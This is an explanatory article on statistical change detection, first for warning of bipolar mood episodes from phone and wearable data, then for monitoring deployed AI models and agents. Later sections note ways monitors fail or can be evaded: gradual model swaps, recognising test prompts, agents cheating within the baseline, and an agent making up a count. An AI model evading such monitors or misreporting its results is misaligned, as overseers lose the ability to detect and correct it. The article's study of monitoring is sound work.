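The allowance k is usually half the shift the designer wants to detect, which is also the default in the statistics program JMP. This choice comes from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is with and without a change. Let y be the number of standard deviations by which tonight's sleep falls short of the mean, and suppose that an episode would raise the average of y from 0 to δ. If the values follow a bell curve, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is δ(y − δ/2), so a night is evidence for the change if y is above δ/2 and against it if y is below. The CUSUM adds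 up this evidence and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative.

A CUSUM can detect a change faster than an EWMA when the designer knows the size of the change in advance. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, says that a CUSUM with k = δ/2 detects a shift of δ faster than any other chart with the same rate of false alarms. But mood episodes vary in size, and a CUSUM tuned to large shifts detects small ones more slowly than necessary, and vice versa.

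Tuning also explains some of the disagreement between published comparisons. In *Robust Adaptive Control Charts* (2019), an adaptive version of the CUSUM was fastest for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations and the EWMA for shifts of 0.3 to 1, but the CUSUMs were tuned to a shift of 0.15, which put them at a disadvantage for anything larger. Schat, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2023) simulated mood ratings and found that the EWMA and CUSUM both clearly outperformed Shewhart's chart for small to moderate changes. For most patients, the choice between the two probably matters less than their settings. Smit and colleagues prefer the EWMA partly because a simple formula gives its limits. Combining the two methods doesn't seem to help much. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) found that the simple CUSUM was generally at least as fast as a mixed EWMA-CUSUM chart,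 apart from a slight disadvantage for very small shifts present from the start of monitoring.

### False alarms and detection delay

A designer can make any chart detect changes sooner by narrowing its limits, but the chart will also raise more false alarms. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, or ARL0, the expected time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay, or ARL1, is the expected time from a real change to the alarm.

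In practice, the designer chooses λ and ARL0 first, then finds the matching L with software or a published table, such as the one in SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*. Guth and colleagues chose an ARL0 of 180 days, which gave an L of 2.536. A common choice in industry is 370, the value that Shewhart's three-standard-deviation rule produces. With daily data, an ARL0 of 370 means roughly one false alarm per patient per year.

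Comparing charts is fair only if they have the same ARL0. If the Shewhart chart's limits are narrowed until it also has an ARL0 of 180 days, it takes about 10 nights on average to detect a drop of 1.5 standard deviations, while the EWMA takes about five. These figures allow for ordinary variation from night to night, which the table above leaves out.

An ARL0 of 180 days is an average, and the time to a false alarm varies widely around it. About 15% of healthy patients would have a false alarm within the first 30 days, and half would have one by about day 125, but a few would go years without one. False alarms also tend to last, because a running average that has drifted over the limit takes time to return.

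A longer ARL0 delays detection more when the change is small. In a simulated example, Smit and colleagues raised ARL0 from 100 to 1,000 observations, and the alarm for a shift of one standard deviation came only three observations later. Under a standard approximation for a one-sided CUSUM tuned to the shift, the same tenfold increase lengthens the average delay from about 6 days to 10 for a shift of one standard deviation, but from about 30 days to more than 80 for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation. If an episode's early signs are that faint, a chart strict enough to avoid most false alarms will probably signal too late to give early warning.

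Smit and colleagues recommend choosing ARL0 according to how burdensome it is to respond to an alarm. A mechanic can check a bottling machine quickly, so a short ARL0 does little harm. A therapist's visit is more burdensome, which justifies a longer ARL0. Xie describes the same trade-off for language models, where the alarm threshold has to limit false alarms during normal operation without delaying detection too much.

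Schreuder and colleagues monitored only for increases in negative mood, because they wanted to predict depression. Monitoring for bipolar disorder needs both an upper and a lower limit, since mania and depression can push the same measurement in opposite directions. A chart with two limits can give a false alarm at either one, so the limits have to be wider to keep the same ARL0.

### Independent observations

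The calculations so far assume that each observation is independent of the last. Measurements of sleep, mood and movement rarely are, because each tends to resemble the one before it, a property called autocorrelation. It produces runs of short nights that look like a lasting change. *The CHEWMA Chart*, a paper on monitoring the air around cultural heritage, explains that the EWMA and CUSUM are especially prone to false alarms from such runs because they accumulate evidence over time.

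Even moderate autocorrelation can cause many more false alarms. Suppose the correlation between one night's sleep and the next is 0.3 and fades steadily over longer gaps. With λ at 0.15, the running average then varies about 30% more than the usual formula assumes. The share of days outside the limits rises from 1.1% to about 5%, even though the patient's average sleep hasn't changed.

For measurements taken several times a day, Schat and colleagues (2023) recommend monitoring the daily average, which reduces autocorrelation and helps with missing and skewed data. Averaging won't help with a quantity such as total sleep, which has only one value per day. A designer can instead build a model that predicts each night from the one before and chart the prediction errors. But the model also predicts a short night after a short night, which makes a lasting change harder to see in the errors. With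 a correlation of 0.3 between consecutive nights, a lasting drop of 1.5 standard deviations shrinks to about 1.1 in the prediction errors after the first night.

The same problem arises with language models. A user who gets a refusal may reword the request and try again, so five refusals in one such conversation are much weaker evidence of a change than five refusals to unrelated users. Xie therefore proposes monitoring whether scores differ from what would be expected given what came before them.

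### A known baseline and a single change

ARL0 calculations normally treat the baseline mean and standard deviation as known exactly, but a designer has to estimate them. With 28 independent nights from the invented patient, the estimated mean would typically be off by about nine minutes. If it were nine minutes too high, the lower limit would be only 26 minutes below her true average instead of 35. The estimated variance (the square of the standard deviation) would typically be off by about 27%. Overestimating it makes the chart slower to detect changes, and underestimating it causes more false alarms. According to *A nonparametric control chart based on the Mann-Whitney statistic* (2008), an increase in variance from 1 to 1.1 cut one EWMA chart's ARL0 from 500 to 215.

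*Forecasting the Onset of Depression With Limited Baseline Data Only* (Schat, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2024) reports that simulations suggest a baseline of at least 50 days, but most studies that ask people about their mood several times a day have a week at most. Schat and colleagues tested how well a few days of data could estimate the mean and standard deviation of a person's normal negative mood. The estimated standard deviations correlated with the reference values at 0.36 with two days of data and 0.81 with seven. The means were easier to estimate, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.96. All these correlations are probably too high, because the reference values came from 14 days that included the same two to seven days.

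Data from other people can partly make up for a shortage of baseline data. Vazquez-Montes and colleagues had eight weeks of baseline scores per patient, some of them missing, and in their main analysis they averaged across patients to set one limit for everyone. A shared limit is steadier but ignores that some people's moods normally vary more than others'. As a compromise, Schat and colleagues (2024) tried a statistical model that pulls each person's estimates towards the group average. In their simulations, it detected more small changes than limits based on the person's own few days of data, with slightly more false alarms.

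The simplest charts also assume that normal behaviour stays the same until a single change occurs, but it can differ between weekdays and weekends. Schreuder and colleagues compared each day with baseline days of the same kind, separating weekends from weekdays and days with unpleasant events from days without. In simulations where these circumstances had strong effects, true alarms came up to 16 days earlier. However, false alarms came sooner when the researchers mislabelled some of the events, so the method depends on recording them correctly.

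Successive changes cause a different problem. If a patient goes straight from mania into depression and her sleep lengthens from five hours to ten, her running average will pass through the normal range on the way, and for a few days the chart will show no alarm while she is ill. With language models, an update may change behaviour permanently, so Xie argues that the guarantees may have to be rebuilt afterwards.

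### Many charts at once

A phone produces dozens of features, and giving each its own chart adds more chances of a false alarm. Ten independent charts, each with an ARL0 of 180 days, would produce their first false alarm after about 18 days on average. An AI developer who tracks errors, refusals and tool calls separately for every customer could easily have thousands of charts. The problem is less severe when features are related, because their false alarms overlap, but the designer still has to widen the limits or accept the extra alarms.

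Guth and colleagues monitored three measures of movement and corrected their significance tests for the number of comparisons, multiplying the smallest p-value for depression by 15. This correction makes false findings about which measures are associated with episodes less likely, but it doesn't reduce the false alarms a patient would experience, because the limits on the charts stay the same. Multivariate versions of the EWMA and CUSUM combine several measurements into one chart with a single ARL0, but they need even longer baselines because they also have to estimate how the measurements vary together.

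### Baseline methods and trained classifiers

A control chart can be used to monitor a patient who has never had an episode while wearing a sensor. A classifier needs examples of mania to learn to recognise it, and these were scarce even in the large study by Lim and colleagues. AI developers have a similar shortage when they worry about a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. A control chart might still detect such a failure if the failure changes something the developer measures.

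The chart reacts to any sufficiently large change, even a harmless one such as a holiday or a new type of task. A classifier trained on enough episodes can learn that short sleep matters more when activity also rises, or that travel alone means little. It can also learn to detect a harmful action that the chart would treat as normal because it is common in the baseline. But it may miss an episode or incident that doesn't resemble its training examples.

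Baseline methods still need some labels, because somebody has to confirm that the baseline was normal. Guth and colleagues could check this with clinicians' ratings. The average mania score was 1.06 both in the baseline and in later euthymia, compared with 9.57 in the first week of a manic or hypomanic episode. AI developers have no equivalent of these ratings, and if an agent was already cheating on its tasks during the baseline period, the same cheating later would not trigger an alarm.

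The two approaches can also be combined. A developer could train a classifier to score each agent run for signs of cheating, then plot the scores on a CUSUM chart to detect a lasting rise too small to stand out in any single run. For a patient, the chart could track a classifier's daily estimate of the probability of mania instead of her hours of sleep. The chart would still need a baseline of her scores when well, and the classifier would still need labelled episodes to train on.

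## Can passive data warn of a mood episode before it begins?

A control chart or classifier can warn of a mood episode only if the patient's behaviour changes before the episode starts. To test whether it does, researchers need to know the start date. Suppose a patient tells her psychiatrist in June that she became depressed on 20 April, when it was really 17 April. A change in her sleep on 18 April would seem to precede the episode by two days, although she was already ill. Guth and colleagues argue that a three-day error can make it hard to distinguish predicting an episode from confirming one, especially when forecasts cover only a few days.

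### The BipoSense study

Researchers in Dresden designed the BipoSense study to date mood episodes more precisely. *Digital phenotyping* (Ebner-Priemer, Mühlbauer and colleagues, 2020) found that earlier studies most often lasted 12 weeks and rated patients once a month. A monthly depression rating covers about four days, so six ratings cover about 24 days of a half-year and leave the other 158 unknown.

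In the year-long study, a psychologist interviewed each patient every two weeks to establish whether they had been in a mood episode during the previous 14 days. A phone app recorded movement, calls and screen use. Patients also rated their mood and logged their sleep each evening, so the sleep data are self-reported.

The researchers recruited people who were well at the start but had experienced at least three episodes in the previous five years. The 29 patients in the analysis completed 97% of their interviews, and the app recorded data on 99% of days. Even in this high-risk group, seven patients had no episode all year. The first report lists 39 episodes, only three of them full mania, so the study's findings on "mania" mostly concern hypomania. Later papers list 50 episodes in the same patients, probably because the researchers divided the records differently.

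The later papers assign a mood state to every day, but they still depend on what patients could remember of the previous two weeks. Ebner-Priemer and colleagues themselves warned that a diagnostic interview covering two weeks leaves the exact start of an episode uncertain. The dating is still much better than in studies where researchers see patients every two or three months.

### Control charts on phone and location data

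*Predicting depressive and manic episodes in patients with bipolar disorder* (2025), by Vera Ludwig and other BipoSense researchers, applied control charts to the standard sensor data. The team considers a monitor clinically useful if it detects at least 50% of episodes with a specificity of at least 95%, which they equate with about one false alarm a month. Five per cent of days is one and a half days a month, so the two figures match only if false alarms often last more than one day.

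The charts did not reliably detect current episodes or the weeks before them, even after the researchers adjusted the settings. Limits based on each patient's own baseline worked no better than standard clinical cutoffs. Patients' daily mood ratings detected current episodes better than the sensors did, perhaps partly because the diagnosis also relied on what patients told the psychologist. But self-rated mood gave only limited warning before an episode, which suggests that the sensors aren't the only problem.

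Guth and colleagues suspected that measures such as daily distance were too crude. They used GPS readings to identify the places where a patient spent at least 20 minutes of the day, including at least 10 in a row. They then counted the places and the moves between them, and calculated the median time spent at each place. They expected depressed patients to visit fewer places and stay longer, and manic patients to do the opposite.

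The researchers applied their EWMA charts to the records of 28 patients, which covered 10,213 days and 46 episodes, 26 of them depressive. They compared the three measures across nine phases, such as the week before a depressive episode or the second week of a manic one, in 27 tests. Six results were statistically significant, but only two remained so after correction for the number of tests. Both concerned the median time at each place. One was in the first week of mania or hypomania and the other was from the third week of depression onwards, so neither gave warning before an episode began.

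Even these two results are hard to interpret, because the paper is inconsistent about what its odds ratios measure. Both were 1.001. If they compare days inside and outside the chart's limits, the difference is negligible. If they refer to minutes spent at each place, patients stayed slightly longer there during mania as well as depression, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis.

No measure reached both 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Guth and colleagues tried many chart settings and chose the best using the same episodes they tested them on, which should have made the results look better than they would in a clinic. In seven cases they also had to take the chart limits from a later period in the year when the patient was well, which a live monitor could not do. The paper shows more encouraging charts from two patients, but the researchers say they picked these as the best illustrations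 of the idea.

### Critical slowing down

Control charts such as these look for a change in the average level of a behaviour, while another approach looks for a change in how the behaviour fluctuates. The latter comes from research on systems such as ecosystems and financial markets, which can shift abruptly from one stable state to another. According to *Early warning signals in psychopathology* (2020), it appeals to psychiatry because it might reveal a coming shift even if nobody understands what causes the illness.

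A patient's mood can be pictured as a ball resting at the bottom of a valley, which represents their stable state. Everyday events give the ball small pushes up the sides. If the valley gradually becomes shallower, the ball takes longer to roll back after each push, which is called critical slowing down. Eventually the valley disappears, and the ball rolls into a neighbouring one, which represents depression or mania.

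A simple equation shows what this would look like in daily data:

x_(t+1) = φx_t + e_t

Here x_t is how far today's value lies from the patient's usual level, e_t is a new random disturbance, and φ (between 0 and 1) is the share of today's deviation that remains tomorrow. As recovery slows, φ rises towards 1, and so does the autocorrelation from one day to the next, which equals φ. The variance also rises, because more of the older disturbances remains when new ones arrive. If the disturbances have variance σ², the variance V of the patient's behaviour satisfies V = φ²V + σ², which gives V = σ² ÷ (1 − φ²).

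| φ | Share of a disturbance left after three days | Variance (if σ² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 1.10 |
| 0.6 | 22% | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 73% | 5.26 |

Autocorrelation causes false alarms on a control chart, but here a rise in autocorrelation is the signal. Researchers usually calculate it over a moving window of recent days, and a short window gives a rough estimate. With 14 days of data, the typical error in φ is about 0.25, so a rise from 0.3 to 0.6 is hard to distinguish from chance. The typical error in the variance is about 40%, roughly the same as the increase between the table's first two rows. A longer window would reduce these errors but respond more slowly to changes.

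The theory also applies only to certain kinds of change. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* (2025) argues that variance and autocorrelation give warning only if the system starts at a stable point that gradually loses its stability. A sudden large shock, such as a bereavement, could push even a stable patient into an episode without either warning sign appearing first. If a patient's mood normally moves in cycles, it has no single stable point to start from.

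### From depression to bipolar disorder

Van de Leemput and colleagues brought critical slowing down into depression research in 2014. That year, Bos and De Jonge responded that it was a great idea that still needed empirical proof. *Testing for the Presence of Correlation Changes in a Multivariate Time Series* later reanalysed data from an early test case, a man with major depression. He rated his mood and experiences up to ten times a day for 239 days while he came off an antidepressant, and only the pharmacist knew when the dose was falling. The turning point in his depression came on day 127. His data can illustrate the theory, but a single transition can't show how often the same signals appear when no episode follows.

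The early tests in bipolar disorder were also small. *Efficacy of early warning signals and spectral periodicity for predicting transitions* (Kunkels, Riese and colleagues, 2021) looked for the signals in activity records from wrist-worn devices. Later researchers disagree about how encouraging its results were.

*Anticipating manic and depressive transitions in patients with bipolar disorder* (Bos, Schreuder and colleagues, 2022) shows why possible warning signals need to be compared with uneventful periods. Patients repeatedly rated momentary states such as feeling down or full of energy, and 15 transitions into mania or depression occurred. Autocorrelation or variability rose significantly in at least one state before every transition, but these signals were also common when no transition followed. Autocorrelation rose in an average of 5.6 states before mania, 4.5 before depression and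 4.3 without a transition. Variability rose in an average of 6.7 states before mania but only 2.8 before depression, compared with 5.3 without a transition. Four patients had two transitions each, and the signals before the first often did not recur before the second.

Ludwig, Bittendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning signals of bipolar relapse*, ran the largest test so far, using 30 depressive and 20 manic or hypomanic episodes from BipoSense. They calculated the autocorrelation, variance and average of 17 individual measures and three combined ones over 14-day windows. Then they compared each of the two weeks before an episode with days of stable mood. They ran separate tests for depression and mania, 240 in total.

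Several measures changed significantly, even after correction for multiple tests. Before depression, most of the changes matched the theory, with rises in autocorrelation or variance. Before mania, some contradicted it, with falls in the variance of daily steps, time in vehicles and waking time. Only three individual measures had a consistent change in autocorrelation or variance across both weeks, and two of those came from the sleep diary, not the sensors.

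On average, patients covered more distance at walking or cycling speed before depressive episodes as well as before manic ones, although people usually move less once they are depressed. Ludwig and colleagues speculate that moving house, travelling for work or other demands may have kept patients busy and contributed to the relapse. If so, a monitor designed to detect milder depressive behaviour would miss this warning sign.

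The combined measures reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.88, but the researchers say the models are "not truly predictive". Each model adjusted for how often that patient had episodes during the study, which a clinic could not know in advance. For the early week before depression, nine models with different predictors all scored between 0.852 and 0.865. This similarity suggests that most of their performance came from the patient-level adjustment they shared. Even with this advantage, none met the target of 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

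Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026), in *Green space exposure predicts manic episodes in bipolar disorder*, found a more consistent pattern in the same patients. They combined GPS records with satellite images to estimate how much vegetation surrounded each patient. In each of the two weeks before mania or hypomania, patients' surroundings tended to be less green and to vary more in greenery from day to day. Neither change appeared before depression. The signal still generally fell short of the clinical target. It may also partly reflect changes in how far patients travelled, since total distance also varied more before mania.

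Repeated use of one dataset makes such findings less secure. The two studies by Guth and colleagues and the one by Ludwig and colleagues included a total of 339 main tests on much the same episodes. Each paper's correction for multiple testing covered only its own tests. The green-space result therefore needs to be confirmed in new patients before anyone builds a monitor on it.

### Evidence of a few days' warning

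The strongest claims of advance warning come from a Canadian group led by Abigail Ortiz, whose patients wore an Oura smart ring. *Day-to-day variability in sleep and activity* (2025) followed 164 people for a median of 495 days, during which 50 had at least one hypomanic episode. The earliest sign, a change in how much sleep stages varied within a night, had an average sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 80%. Kutcher and colleagues report that this change appeared a median of three days before onset.

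Three days could be enough for a phone call and a change of medication, but the study identified episodes from patients' weekly ratings of their symptoms over the past week, which can't date an onset to within three days. The ring may therefore have been detecting hypomania that had already begun. Patients with poor insight may also have recognised their hypomania late. The Mental Elf's *Can sleep and activity changes really predict mania in bipolar disorder?*, a review on a mental health research blog, adds that the participants were mostly well educated and in work or study. The results may not apply to people who are more socially excluded.

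*Day-to-day variability in activity levels detects transitions to depressive symptoms* (Ortiz, Halabi and colleagues, 2025) reported a longer warning time for depression. The study followed 127 patients and identified 168 periods of at least two weeks in which self-rated symptoms exceeded a cutoff. An algorithm searched the ring data for sudden changes, or spikes, in variability. These spikes came a median of seven days before onset for daily steps and four days before for deep sleep.

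The seven-day figure is weak evidence of early warning, because spikes unrelated to depression could produce the same result. The researchers counted a spike as an early detection if it fell within the 14 days before onset. Unrelated spikes would be spread evenly across that window, so their median lead would also be seven days. The four-day lead for deep sleep is harder to attribute to chance, but it is short compared with the uncertainty in the onset date. The researchers also analysed the data retrospectively, scaling each patient's data using the lowest and highest values in the whole record, which a live monitor would not yet have.

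Jakobsen and colleagues found even longer warning times in activity data from wrist-worn devices. According to *The Dynamics of Mood in Bipolar Disorder* (2025), their algorithm flagged changes about 11 days before depression and 16 days before hypomania. But Ludwig and colleagues note that the study had only eight episodes and assessed patients every two months, so its onset dates could easily be wrong by more than the roughly five-day difference between those warning times.

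The studies that report the most warning tend to have less precise onset dates, while BipoSense dated episodes more carefully and found weaker signals. The early warnings may still be real, because the Canadian group also used a ring instead of a phone and had more patients. Repeating its analysis with interviews every two weeks would show how much of the warning time remains.

### Long-term risk and dated warnings

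ICT&health's *Wearables offer early warning of depression relapse* (2026) describes a February 2026 McMaster University study of 93 adults who had recovered from major depression, not bipolar disorder. The participants wore activity trackers for one to two years. Those with more irregular sleep had nearly twice the risk of relapse, and a weak contrast between daytime activity and night-time rest was one of the strongest predictors.

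Irregular sleep is a risk marker here because it identifies people who are more likely to relapse at some point, whereas a dated warning has to identify when. According to the news report, about 60% of people relapse within five years of recovery. If that risk were spread evenly over time, an average person would have about a 1.4% chance of relapse in any four weeks. Doubling that for people who sleep irregularly gives 2.8%, so an alarm that sounded whenever a person slept irregularly would be wrong about 97% of the time. The marker could still help a psychiatrist decide whom to see more often.

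The McMaster researchers also found that sleep often became more erratic in the weeks before a relapse, which comes closer to indicating when an episode will begin. Benicio Frey, a professor of psychiatry at McMaster, imagines a smartwatch that alerts its wearer that an episode is "very likely coming within the next four weeks". To support such an alert, the researchers would need to show how often sleep became equally erratic when no relapse followed.

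Similar risk markers exist in bipolar disorder. Kutcher and colleagues describe a study by Esaki and colleagues in which patients whose sleep duration varied more had higher rates of relapse later. This difference between patients does not establish that a patient's sleep changes shortly before she relapses, because she may have slept irregularly for years.

### Explanations for weak prediction

Perhaps the sensors measure the wrong things. In BipoSense, sleep, activity and communication together explained only 3.2% of the daily variation in manic symptoms, even when the measures and symptoms came from the same day. The phones could not record sleep stages or heart rate, and a phone cannot detect restlessness when its owner leaves it on a table. The ring results make finer measures of sleep worth pursuing. However, Guth and colleagues used GPS measures to try to get closer to the symptoms,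 and this did not solve the problem. Asking patients directly about their mood did not solve it either, although behaviour might change before patients notice anything.

The shortage of episodes explains why the results are uncertain better than it explains why the monitors failed. The 20 manic and hypomanic episodes in BipoSense came from only 11 patients. Even if a monitor detected 10 of 20 independent episodes, its true sensitivity could plausibly lie anywhere from 27% to 73%, so the study can't establish whether a monitor meets a 50% target. Small samples make it easy to miss a weak signal, but they also make it easier to find settings that happen to suit the available episodes. The BipoSense researchers looked for such settings and still fell short. A strong signal common to most patients would probably have shown up.

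Some episodes may also have no prodrome, or early changes that a sensor could detect. Guth and colleagues note that patients sometimes describe switching from stable mood into an episode overnight. Ludwig and colleagues cite research in which between 28% and 50% of patients failed to recognise early signs before a recurrence, but these patients may still have had changes of the kind that passive sensing is meant to detect. If half of all episodes did begin without early changes, even a perfect monitor of early signs could detect only 50% of episodes in advance, which is the BipoSense target.

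BipoSense can't settle the question because it counted every day in the two weeks before an episode as prodromal, whether or not the patient had any symptoms. If an episode began overnight, the monitor was expected to detect a change that did not exist. If a patient's behaviour began to change four weeks ahead, an alarm in the first two of those weeks counted as false. BipoSense also classed symptoms too mild for a diagnosis as stable mood, so some of the "normal" comparison days may have included the beginnings of an episode.

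A better test would have clinicians rate mild symptoms frequently before each episode, then compare sensor data from patients who had early symptoms with data from those who did not. If the sensors missed episodes with clear early symptoms, researchers would need better features. If they missed only the sudden ones, monitoring could still aim to recognise an episode in its first days. This would leave little time before hypomania could be diagnosed, since it can meet the criteria after four days. A depressive episode must last two weeks to meet the criteria, so an alarm on its third day would come 11 days before a psychiatrist could diagnose it.

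## How are deployed AI systems monitored for abnormal behaviour?

Monitoring an AI system involves the same steps as monitoring a patient: choosing what to record, deciding what is normal and setting a rule for when to raise an alarm. But developers can do things that psychiatrists can't, such as asking a language model the same question every hour for months, or returning an agent to the middle of a failed task and letting it try again. The table outlines four methods.

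| Method | What it records | What it takes as normal | What triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The probabilities a model gives to possible first tokens of its reply | The previous day's probabilities | A very large difference between one day and the next |
| CUSUM on an agent's steps | The text, token probabilities and tool use at each step | Runs without a failure | An accumulation of steps that differ from what healthy runs would predict |
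| Monitoring by betting | A stream of texts or images | A small sample from before monitoring began | Large winnings for a program that bets on a change |
| Review by a language model | The whole trajectory | No baseline, only a description of misconduct | A verdict that the agent broke a rule or went against the user's intent |

### Checking whether a model has changed

Many companies use language models through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a model on a provider's computers. The provider may alter the model to block misuse, compress it to save money or move it to different hardware. The customer has no direct way to tell when this happens. Three times in 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with a modified system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation). Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and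 a bad update for the third.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a cheap test for such changes. Some APIs return the logarithms of token probabilities along with the text. The test sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. The prompt can be meaningless because most modifications alter the whole model and so affect its response to almost any prompt.

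Even an unchanged model gives slightly different probabilities each time. The provider processes requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch affect the result. Successive requests may also go to different chips. The researchers therefore average each token's log probability over several replies, then compare two sets of replies:

S = (|a_1 − b_1| + |a_2 − b_2| + … + |a_n − b_n|) ÷ n

Here a_1 is the first token's average log probability in one set, b_1 is its average in the other, and n is the number of different tokens. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 on Monday and −0.6, −1.2 and −3.5 on Tuesday, S is (0.1 + 0 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.2. To judge whether chance could explain S, the researchers shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and count how often the shuffled sets give an S at least as large.

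The log-probability method was tested on five small open-weight models, whose internal numbers (weights) anyone can download. Each model had 58 altered versions, made by training it further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. Using ten replies from each version, the method distinguished altered models from the originals with an AUC of 0.915. A test using 100 algebra questions reached 0.878, and one that compared longer written answers reached 0.670. The difference between the log-probability and algebra results is within the margin of error, but at GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $332 with algebra questions. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a common form of extra training that changes the weights very little.

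Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model from a particular provider, every hour for more than four months. Each hour they calculated S by comparing the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

A limit of twelve standard deviations is much stricter than the three in Shewhart's rule, but the project involved about 375,000 hourly checks. If S followed a bell curve, a limit of three would have flagged about 500 of them even if nothing had changed. The other condition is also strict, because an S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. Many of the small alterations in the benchmark would probably not have met this condition, so the AUC of 0.915 overstates the live alarm's sensitivity.

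The rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 involved open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. The rule flagged none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers could not confirm any of the suspected changes. When they asked providers about earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

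An alarm doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters. At one endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the system converts text into tokens. The rule can also miss important changes. It always compares each day with the previous one, so a provider could replace a model gradually without triggering an alarm. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and keep answering them with the old model. The method works only where log probabilities are available, which was true of 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers.

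### Following an agent's steps

An agent can fail even if its model has not changed. It may repeat the same search indefinitely, make one tool error after another or lose track of its task. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor for detecting such failures during a run. The monitor takes less than a millisecond per step, far less time than having a second language model read each step.

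The basic version of the monitor reduces each step to 43 numbers. Thirty-two summarise the text, which in later versions includes what the tools returned, and four describe how uncertain the model was about its tokens. The other seven describe the action, such as which tool the agent used, how long it took and whether it produced an error. A small neural network, trained only on healthy runs, uses the steps so far to predict the next step's numbers. The monitor divides each prediction error by its usual size in healthy runs and squares it. The step's "surprise" is the largest of these results, averaged over several such networks.

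One surprising step may mean little, so the monitor adds up the surprise across steps with a CUSUM, as a control chart does with short nights. It keeps separate sums for text, uncertainty and actions and uses the highest, so that a change in the four uncertainty numbers isn't diluted by the other 39. Dubey sets the threshold so that the highest sum ever exceeds it in only 5% of a second group of healthy runs. The false-alarm rate is therefore a share of runs, not a length of time like ARL0.

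Dubey tested the monitor and several variants on 2,823 recorded runs, introducing a failure at a known step in 1,002 of them. Detection varied with the type of failure. Across nine collections of runs, the main monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops. It caught 66% to 86% of abrupt changes of goal in four of the five collections that included them, but no version that measured step-by-step surprise caught slow changes of goal. When a tool returned the wrong document, the main monitor caught at most 20% of cases, because the agent carried on normally with the bad information. Adding measurements of the content, such as how well a search result matched the query, raised detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%.

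Token probabilities, which work well for detecting a changed model, did not help here. Removing them left the AUC unchanged in the four collections where Dubey tried it. An agent can evidently go wrong without assigning lower probabilities to the words it produces.

A CUSUM also needs time to accumulate evidence. Dubey compared the monitor with a simpler one that measures how far each step lies from the healthy average and ignores earlier steps. When at least nine steps remained after the failure began, the CUSUM monitor detected 40 percentage points more failures than the simpler one, but when three or fewer remained, it detected only 9 points more. Many real failures end quickly. In AFTraj-2K, a collection of trajectories from other researchers, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the failure's onset. The CUSUM monitor's AUC there was 0.745, but at the 5% false-alarm setting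 it caught only 4.8% of failures, about as many as random alarms would catch.

Dubey's monitor also did not transfer from one model to another. When calibrated on runs by Qwen2.5 7B, it was close to chance on Llama 3.1 8B doing the same kind of task (an AUC of 0.527) and flagged 75% of the healthy runs. Which steps count as surprising depends on the model, and calibrating the monitor on Llama's own healthy runs raised the AUC to 0.885.

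Failures that arose naturally were harder to detect. Dubey ran an agent 30 times at a setting that makes its word choices more random, and 11 runs failed. Seven stopped without an answer. The monitor missed all seven, but a five-line program that looked for an unfinished final step caught them. In three other runs the agent made up a count, and the monitor caught one of these. Even with a baseline from runs at the same setting, the monitor flagged 36% of healthy runs.

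The most accurate checks in the paper need no baseline. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the figures its tools returned, and another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task required. On one set of runs, the first check alone caught 60% of failures and the two together caught 96%, with no false alarms in 63 correct runs. The behavioural monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 of the 63 correct runs (17%). Dubey had designed the checks after looking at failures in those runs, but on 120 new runs they still caught 93% of failures with no false alarms. They are accurate because these tasks have a total to recalculate and a known list of required calls. A request to improve an essay has neither, so a developer would have to rely on less exact methods.

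Dubey also used the checks to repair failed runs, by returning the agent to the last step where it gathered facts and letting it continue. Simply trying again rescued 16% of 55 failed runs. Telling the agent which check it had failed rescued 45%, which raised the share of all 120 tasks completed correctly from 52% to 73%. Giving the agent details of the error, often including the correct total, rescued 36%, so the prompt to look again seems to have mattered more than the answer. The CUSUM did not select these runs, so the improvement is evidence for the checks, not the behavioural monitor.

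### Betting on a change

Both of these monitors use measurements that the designer chose in advance. Choosing them is difficult for free text, which can change in many ways. A monitor that tracks only length would miss a change of tone, while one that tracks hundreds of qualities would need wider limits to avoid false alarms. Choosing the measurement after looking at the data can also produce false alarms, because a program that searches any stretch of data for a peculiarity will find one that arose by chance.

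Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, allow the measurement to change during monitoring while still controlling false alarms. They treat monitoring as a betting game. A program they call the bettor uses the observations so far to guess what has changed, and must commit to this guess before it receives the next observation. If the guess is right, the bettor's imaginary wealth tends to grow.

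One of their experiments used restaurant reviews, of which 52% originally mentioned the restaurant's ambiance. Suppose the bettor guesses that such mentions have become more common. It gives a review a score of 1 if it mentions ambiance and 0 if it doesn't. The return, r, is this score minus its normal average of 0.52, and the bettor's wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λr)

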